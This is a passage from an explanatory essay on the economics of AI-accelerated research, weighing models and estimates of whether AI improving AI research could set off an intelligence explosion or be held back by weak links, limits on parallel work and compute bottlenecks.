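In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means only that growth speeds up until the model stops being useful. If 3% of tasks must always be left to people, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves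 improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

Even in the fast version, the explosion takes about 40 years, because machines must first become able to do nearly all of the remaining tasks. But the date depends on when machines in general start to improve as fast as computers. The simulated economy was already growing at twice the normal rate in 2020, so if the change begins later, the explosion will also come later.

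Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The figure in the March version of the paper was just under 10%, so the paper seems to have been revised since then.

### The case for faster automation

Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, raising growth to at least 30% a year by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with a steady share of income going to machines, 30% growth requires machines to take over about 20% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3, or about 15% if σ is 0.5. The actual rate in private business has been 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only 4.2% between 1987 and 2017.

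Automation has never come close to that speed, but past rates may be a poor guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data leaves out what people have learned about AI in the last three to five. He accepts the model as an account of how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts that its numbers will hold in future. This is a reasonable objection to the slower simulation. It is weaker against the faster one, which already assumes a sharp break with the past, although the size of that break comes from an older technology.

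Coey also questions the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task together. He argues that a company held back by one task would direct its research at that task. This is probably his best point, because the more a weak link holds back everything else, the more a company would gain by strengthening it. But some links stay weak because they are hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power stations has risen only modestly and is subject to physical limits.

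He also suggests that AI could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would make research get harder more slowly and fits Benjamin Jones's earlier research on the burden of knowledge. He proposes adding digital workers to the model as well, since their numbers could grow much faster than the human population. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task the machines can do. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or could do tasks much sooner than other machines.

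Finally, Coey points out that people and machines often do a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people get no help from machines on the tasks they still do, so the last human tasks improve very slowly. But a nurse with a good diagnostic program may do a better job than a nurse without one, even if the program could not do the job alone. Allowing for such help would speed up growth, though nobody knows by how much. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he has not built one. Such a model would also need to treat AI that improves AI separately from other research, which Jones and Tonetti's does not.

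### What has happened in programming

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI has taken over much of it quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Writing code is one step towards a release, and people also have to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what doesn't.

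We would expect these results if σ is below one, but they are not enough to determine its value. If σ is 0.5 and coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, 2.8 times as much coding would produce 30% more releases. If σ is close to one, the same increase in coding would produce 30% more releases if coding made up about 25% of the work. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the largest of the increases in coding and may not describe the same programmers as the 30%. Releases also differ in size, so their total content could have risen by more than their number.

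The gap between coding and releases may also shrink as companies reassign their staff. Much of the gain in the ceiling formula comes from people moving to the tasks that machines cannot do, and a software company needs time to turn programmers into testers and designers. If releases catch up with coding after that change, part of the present gap was only a delay. If they still lag far behind, the remaining human work is probably a serious weak link.

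## When machines improve the machines that do research

AI companies write software too, so a program that helps programmers also helps build its own successor. If the successor helps programmers more, the next one may come even sooner. This is Good's loop, and Jones and Tonetti's model leaves it out because it does not separate AI research from other research. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much research each improvement adds, compared with how much harder it makes the next improvement.

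### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get if it reinvested its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started at the University of Chicago in 1942. A uranium atom split by a neutron releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

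Yudkowsky calls this number k. If k is well below one, he expects AI to produce an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI's improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work that goes into it. Then 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 3. If the AI adds those 3 units to its work, the improvement rises only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy.

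If k is slightly above one, machines would speed up economic growth gradually, a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is far above one, an AI could quickly become much more intelligent by rewriting its own software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defends this last possibility. He points out that human evolution did not need exponentially longer periods to produce each large gain in intelligence. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could in effect do. The second argument is stronger because it rests on a real difference between machines and people. Evolution is weak evidence about research, since engineers don't work by random mutation and may face difficulties that didn't arise in evolution. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the evolutionary argument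 "incredibly oversimplified".

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, partly because research gets harder over time. If each improvement to an AI takes more work than the last, the AI's growing ability may all go into overcoming the added difficulty. Measurements by Bloom and his co-authors support this premise but don't settle the argument. In their data, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet each doubling of chip density made the next only about 14% harder. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort, progress would have sped up. Research can therefore get harder, as Thorstad says, while the returns are still large enough to outweigh the difficulty, as Yudkowsky argues.

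### The condition for an explosion

The idea production function turns this dispute into a comparison of two numbers. Suppose machines do all the research, and their effective number rises in proportion to A, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling the research staff. Research effort R then equals cA, where c is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

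and dividing by A gives

growth rate = δ c^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and in the equation A reaches infinity in finite time. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, even though machines do all the research and keep getting better at it.

The next table sets λ at 1 and starts each case with A at 1 and growing by 10% a year.

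| Years | β = 3.1: A | Growth | β = 1: A | Growth | β = 0.2: A | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.9% | 1.6 | 10% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 10% | 7.5 | 50% |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.8% | 3.3 | 10% | 56 | 250% |
| 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.8% | 3.5 | 10% | infinite | infinite |

With β at 0.2, little changes in the first five years, and nearly all the acceleration comes in the last three. As in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, an infinite result means only that the equation is no longer useful.

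Duplication makes an explosion harder. If λ is 0.5, β has to be below 0.5 for one to occur. The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call the *return to research effort* and write as r. It measures how many times a technology doubles each time the total amount of research behind it doubles. When r is above one, each doubling of research produces more than enough new machine labour for the next doubling. The American economy as a whole has an r of about 0.3, whether λ is 1 and β is 3.1 or λ is 0.5 and β is 1.8.

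This does not rule out an explosion in the whole economy, because the number of machines can rise faster than general productivity. If a 1% rise in A came with a 4% rise in the effective number of machines, the condition would be 4λ > β, which a β of 3.1 would satisfy. Computers have improved much faster than the economy overall. Recent models therefore treat AI software, chips and the rest of the economy separately instead of combining them in a single A.

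### How quickly AI software gets harder to improve

AI software can improve by reaching the same performance with less computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If a company can run its automated researchers with half the computing, it can run twice as many of them on the same chips. In this feedback loop, the reduction in computing is therefore the measure of progress to use. Bloom and his co-authors had no such basis for choosing between the number of transistors and their usefulness.

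Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. Tadepalli collects several such estimates and adds his own. The last column of the table converts them into β, assuming λ is 1.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
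| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.8 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| AI in general (Tadepalli's own) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

Improving AI software seems to get harder much more slowly than improving the economy does, with β around 1 instead of 3.1. But an explosion would require β to be clearly below 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1.

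Twenty-two researchers and policy experts, some of whom work for AI companies, take the higher estimates seriously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if machines did all AI research, r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way.

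That calculation depends heavily on figures nobody knows well. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 per year. If research effort triples annually, the lower estimate gives an r of 0.37, which would make the loop fade quickly, and the higher one gives 2.1, which would make it explode.

Past progress may also be a poor guide if it depended on ever larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and co-authors showing that improvements to AI software have been much more valuable in large training runs than in small ones. A better training method may achieve little until a company has enough chips to use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, later software improvements could be worth less than the historical figures suggest, and the true r for a loop running on software alone would be lower.

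### Automation in several fields at once

Davidson and colleagues extend the loop beyond software. In their model, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Better chips, for instance, let a company run more automated programmers, whose software helps design the next chips. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

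Under a rough version of their condition, this might take little automation. For chip research alone, a β of 0.2 gives an r of 5. If machines do a fifth of that research, and a 1% improvement in chips makes those machines 1% more productive, research effort rises by about 0.2%, just enough to offset the β of 0.2. With more than 20% of chip research automated, progress would accelerate.

The threshold is one divided by the sum of the returns from each field, so including more fields lowers it. The table uses an r of 1 for software. For research on everything else, it starts with 0.32, the figure for the American economy, and raises this to 0.54 because a more productive economy also invests more. Automating ordinary work adds 1 to the sum, since the extra output can buy more machines.

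| Where machines do part of the work | Sum of returns | Share they must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Chip and software research | 5 + 1 = 6 | 17% |
| All research and ordinary work | 5 + 1 + 0.54 + 1 = 7.54 | 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because the estimated return to chip research is 5. If it were 2.5, they would rise to 40%, 29% and 20%. The return may be lower than 5 because Bloom and his co-authors measured the number of transistors on a chip, and doubling that number may not let a company run twice as many machine researchers for the same money. Chip design may also have become harder in recent years than it was for most of the period from 1971 to 2014.

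In the paper's simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. By the same rough sum, full automation of software research contributes 1, which alone would give only steady exponential progress. The 5% elsewhere adds about 0.33 (5% of 6.54), so the total is 1.33 and growth accelerates. With the lower estimate of r from computer chess, 0.83, the total would still exceed 1, but with an r of 0.6 it would not.

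The six years depend on full automation of software research, which is the hard part. Reaching full automation takes most of the 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume it in software and examine what would follow.

Weak links are the obvious objection to the low thresholds. The rough sum assumes that machine work always makes up the same proportion of the value of research, but with weak links, a laboratory that stopped at 20% automation would soon depend on its human researchers. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but answer that weak links do not prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That is fair in theory, but it means that acceleration could begin at 13% or 20% automation and would need further automation to continue.

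### How much a better model speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed and break the software loop into three links, each measured by an elasticity. More research effort makes AI software more efficient, more efficient software produces more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop accelerates on its own if the product of the three elasticities is greater than one.

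They use an r of 1 for the link from research to efficiency, because both seem to have tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to go 15% faster with the newer model than with the older one.

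The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own). At the time, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

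Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast does not make four times as many discoveries. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point.

At 9%, each improvement in software leads to another a little over half as large. A 10% improvement leads to one of about 5.6%, then one of 3.2%, and so on, until the total reaches about 23%. The loop more than doubles the effect of each human contribution, but the improvements would die out if people stopped contributing.

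The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the 9% is an average, and newer models probably help more per point than older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest nine of the sixteen points, the return would already be at the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on r. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models, the threshold is only about 8% per point, and the current figure would be just enough. It rises to nearly 19% if r is 0.83.

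An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which would produce what they call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that step a hundred times cheaper reduces the total only to $50.5 million, and even making it free would leave the $50 million cost of the other step.

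Some improvements also have ceilings, as the efficiency of lamps does. A program that uses only half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. AI will probably help most with this kind of improvement, since a machine can test in minutes whether a program runs faster. Testing a new basic design for AI models can require an expensive training run, so machines may improve those designs more slowly.

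### Why both range and efficiency must improve

Tadepalli examines the weak-link problem in more detail. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. He holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Under that assumption, an explosion requires both to improve quickly, because neither capability nor efficiency can make up for the other.

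The table shows why, listing the research effort of a laboratory with 100 human researchers when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Machines supply the work of 100 researchers | Machines supply the work of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 396 |
| 90% | 200 | 5,525 |

If machines become a hundred times more efficient but can still do only half of the tasks, research effort only doubles, because people have to do the other half and cannot keep up. If machines learn to do 90% of the tasks but become no more efficient, research effort does not rise, because the laboratory still has the equivalent of 200 researchers and the same machine labour has to cover more tasks. If machines improve in both ways, research effort rises almost 28-fold.

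Tadepalli then writes a condition for each. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes machines η% more efficient and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. An explosion requires

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β.

The first is the same comparison of λ with β, except that the number of machines no longer has to rise in exact proportion to A. The second determines how fast automation has to advance to overcome weak links. With λ and β at 1 and σ at 0.5, for example, every doubling of AI technology must reduce the human share of tasks by at least 29%. If σ were lower, people's tasks would be harder to replace and their share would have to shrink faster.

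Tadepalli tests whether the conditions hold by dividing each kind of progress by the amount needed to keep pace with rising difficulty. A result above one passes. The work AI does per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so efficiency barely passes.

Capability easily passes the test, with a value of 3.45. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers this figure from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets machines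 take over about 60% of the work people still do.

All these inputs are uncertain, so he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. The 49% figure is close to half because the typical estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

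Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, since other reasonable ranges would give another figure. His more useful finding is how much the result depends on a single input, the rate at which efficiency grows. None of the draws produced an explosion when efficiency grew at the slowest fifth of the rates he tried, but 85% did at the fastest fifth. In the central case, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

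### Why the papers reach different results

| | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would follow if machines did all software research? | Is the loop strong enough now? | What would follow if recent trends continued? |
| Chips | Improve, and growth pays for more of them | Fixed in the numerical estimate | Fixed |
| Human tasks in AI research | None left in software | Included in the measured gain | A shrinking share |
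| Result | Infinite growth within six years | A gain of 9% per point, when 15% is needed | An explosion in 49% of draws |

These results are more compatible than they appear. The loop could be too weak today, as Cunningham and colleagues find, but become strong enough as machines take over more tasks, as it does in about half of Tadepalli's draws. Davidson and colleagues simulate what would happen next if machines did all software research. Growth is faster in their simulation partly because it includes the money and chips that a growing economy supplies. Tadepalli leaves these out, and Cunningham and colleagues include them in one version of their model but not in their numerical estimate.

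All three also depend on r for AI software being close to one. If r turned out to be 0.5, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would double to about 30% per point, and the loop in Tadepalli's central case would fade. Davidson and colleagues' simulation would probably not explode unless machines did more than 5% of the work outside software. If r turned out to be 2, the threshold would fall below 8%, and only a shortage of capability could prevent an explosion in Tadepalli's model.

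None of the papers settles whether a shortage of computing for experiments would stop the loop. Automated researchers need chips to run on and chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips for testing. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing would be less of a constraint if small experiments remain informative. AI companies could answer much of this by publishing how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and automated research, but so far they have released very little.

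### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much of its research AI carries out. It divided its work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check them.

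An increase from 1% to 26% in about half a year is extremely fast, but its current effect on research may be modest. If 26% of tasks became free and unlimited and σ were 0.5, research could go at most 1.8 times as fast under the ceiling formula for weak links. The true speedup could be higher if AI also helps people with the other 74%, or lower because AI is neither free nor unlimited.

The index also casts some doubt on Tadepalli's figure for capability. His estimates imply machines should be taking over more than 90% of the remaining human work every year. In Anthropic's index, the human share fell from about 99% to 74% in roughly six months, or about 44% a year. Putting that slower rate into his formula reduces the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. Companies may not yet delegate everything AI could do, and automation may be speeding up, so 0.8 could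 well be too low. But the lower figure suggests capability is a less secure part of the case for an explosion than Tadepalli's central estimate implies.

Other figures from the companies suggest rapid change but do not measure how much faster discoveries arrive. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Engineers there merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Line counts measure the volume of code more than progress in research, since AI may write longer programs than people would.

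OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started below 1%. The company would hardly have devoted so much more computing to AI coding if it weren't useful, but the increase doesn't show how much research the company got from it.

The quality of decisions is a better measure. Anthropic tested its models against human researchers in choosing what to do next in AI research, and its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. If choosing experiments is a weak link, this progress matters more than the amount of code produced. But according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that the gains are still too small for an explosion,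 but that newer systems are probably getting closer.

### Why faster AI research need not speed up other invention

An explosion in AI research requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that help to improve AI software from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends on the narrow abilities. If progress in these doesn't carry over to the broad ones, AI software could improve faster and faster while medicine and farming gained little.

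This could happen because AI learns most easily where it can check its own answers. A program can try thousands of ways to speed up a calculation, time each one and learn from the results. Mathematics and much of programming are similar. But testing a new teaching method means waiting to see how pupils do, and the results will be hard to interpret. So even if research accelerated very rapidly, it might solve old mathematical problems well before it improved schools.

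The two kinds of ability partly overlap. A machine used only to raise scores on AI tests might find a way to learn from far fewer examples. That would be most useful in fields where data are scarce, and it could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the division as permanent.

So far, AI's effects on the wider economy have lagged well behind the large changes that AI companies have reported in their own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, the same years in which AI companies reported those changes. Executives may not notice small gains, and many firms had barely begun to use AI. On average, the executives expected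 AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Even if AI became useful for research of every kind, research in other fields would still keep getting harder. Suppose AI software could supply unlimited free labour for half of the tasks in general research, and people had to do the rest. With σ at 0.5, research effort would rise fourfold. With β at 3.1, this would eventually make the economy about 1.6 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. Improving the software further would add nothing until machines could do some of the remaining tasks.

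## What automated research still has to wait for

Even if an unlimited number of machines could do all the thinking in every field of research, some research would still take time. Cells grow at their own speed, and nobody can design the second experiment in a series before seeing the results of the first. In the weak-link model, researchers whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining tasks and get more of them done, but adding researchers doesn't speed up an experiment that needs a set amount of time to run.

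Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates the effect with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If machines do a share f of the work S times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 of them spent thinking. If machines think 90 times as fast, those 40 weeks shrink to less than half a week and the project takes 60.4 weeks, so research goes about 65% faster. Even instant thinking could not bring it below 60 weeks. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, and its main weakness is that it assumes the other 60 weeks stay the same. A machine that planned better might need fewer experiments. If it needed half as many, the project would take about 30 weeks and research would go more than three times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much waiting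 better planning can eliminate.

### Steps that need earlier results

Adding people speeds up work most when its parts can be done at the same time. A hundred translators can finish a long book much sooner than one, because nobody needs chapter 3 to translate chapter 4. A hundred people in a maze gain less, since they have to reach each junction before they can see what lies beyond it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build AGI, makes the same distinction about money, which speeds up a project with several approaches to try at once but does much less for one in which each problem depends on the solution to the last.

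Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models of automated research overlook this limit. The idea production function allows for duplication through λ, so extra researchers can add less and less, but they always add something. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the engineers at a robot factory can double its productivity in a year. The equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes. But they would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and see what needed fixing next, and no number of engineers could fit several rounds of that into ten minutes.

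Trammell proposes that research effort is limited by either the researchers and their equipment or the tools and methods that let them work at the same time, whichever is scarcer. He calls these tools and methods *parallelization technology*. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. If a laboratory's tools allow at most 1,000 researchers to work usefully together, another 1,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

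Trammell sees two limits in AI research. One is that training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one. The other limit is coordination. A million automated researchers would have to find different things to do, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Machines have an advantage here because a new copy can start with everything the others know, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But he thinks there will still be a limit at any given moment, and that raising it will itself take research.

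If the limit rises as fast as the number of machine researchers, it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth keep accelerating.

The equation shows roughly how fast the limit has to rise. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the value implied by the central estimate for language models. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes the same proportional progress 41% harder. To keep growth steady, each doubling would also have to let 41% more machines work together, and growth would accelerate only if the increase were larger. If the increase were just 20%, growth would slow by about 15% with each doubling, however many machines the company could afford to run.

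Nobody knows the real figure. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to divide their work. If he is right, we can learn little from past growth about where the limit lies. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay on the economics of AI, offers a hint of what such a test might find. It reports that by March 2026 an agent could find improvements to leading methods worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running the agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The reason could be a limit on parallel work, or the agent might have found everything within its ability the first time.

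Trammell does not claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. Automated researchers might also become better at choosing what to work on, which would speed up research without dividing the work further. His argument is best read as a reason to distrust forecasts that derive the date of an explosion from past growth alone.

### The time around the loop

The equation for self-improving machines also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. But an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time, as growth does in several of the economists' models.

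If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit between now and any later date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however large the additions become. Infinite growth by a certain date is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit before it.

Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the computers then do the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so the number of doublings becomes infinite after four years. The table gives the number of doublings completed under this pattern and three others.

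| Years | Every doubling takes 2 years | Time halves, but never falls below 3 months | Times of 2, 1, ⅔, ½, … years | Time halves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | infinite |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | – |
| 10 | 5 | 29 | 82 | – |

In the fourth column, the doublings keep getting quicker, but the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so there are never infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In the third column, the three-month minimum also rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but computers still become more than 500 million times as fast in ten years.

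Ord's result is decisive about whether capability reaches infinity, but much less so about how dramatic an explosion could be. Two of his imaginary loops illustrate this. In the first, generations take 1, ½, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each one multiplies a capability A by 2^A. In the second, the times shrink very slightly faster, but the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity, after about a century. Yet if both start with A at 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, when the second is still at about 3.

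Ord does not expect infinite growth, and says probably nobody in the field does. He thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. An AI can rewrite the instructions that guide it in seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the generation time stopped falling, and then level off.

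Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit for a loop that is already strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large, after allowing for rising difficulty, and each such generation takes a year. More chips and researchers can then make the effect grow at most 1.5-fold a year. Halving the generation time would raise the limit to 2.25-fold. Burtsev also shows that several companies could set off an acceleration together even if none could alone, provided they learn enough from one another. Secrecy could prevent this acceleration, whereas a longer generation time would only slow it.

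An infinite score can also mean less than it seems to. Ord points out that the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system stops making them. METR's time horizon is a little like this. A model with an infinite horizon could reliably complete tasks of the tested kind at any length, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

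In AI research, much of the wait is for computing power. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, however many automated researchers propose them. But a careful researcher might learn as much from ten experiments as a careless one learns from a hundred. If automated researchers could keep learning more from each experiment, a shortage of chips would not stop them.

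Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' thinking can substitute for computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two are good substitutes, but if the proportions hardly changed, companies needed both.

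The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and labor is 2.58. Each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to pay went with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee, which makes the two very good substitutes. A company short of chips could then make up for the shortage with more cognitive work, and whether an explosion followed would depend, as usual, on how λ compares with β.

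The other estimate rests on the suspicion that experiments on small models are a poor guide to large ones. If so, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much of it. One full-sized experiment then costs 100 times as much as before. This approach puts σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that experiments and researchers combine in fixed proportions, so more thinking would add nothing without more experiments.

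The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is below one, software alone could cause an explosion only if β were below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion. If σ is below one, the share of Tadepalli's draws that end in an explosion is also too high, because his model leaves out experiments.

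The data cannot settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training, which the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has a problem too. If it described research correctly, it should not have changed when they allowed for the size of training runs, but it changed completely.

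The number of experiments a company can run depends on how small they can be and still be informative. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, it can run 1,000 times as many. But this would be a one-time gain, and growing models would eventually use it up. To escape the shortage of computing power for good, machines would have to keep learning from ever smaller tests.

Cunningham and colleagues count scarce chips used to run the automated researchers and train the finished model, as well as those used for experiments. Companies need still more chips to serve their customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' pay. If that is right, companies have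 a strong reason to move chips from customers to research, which would ease the shortage for a while. University researchers in the interviews were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, though the companies' researchers may know more about how much their experiments cost.

### Patients and clinical trials

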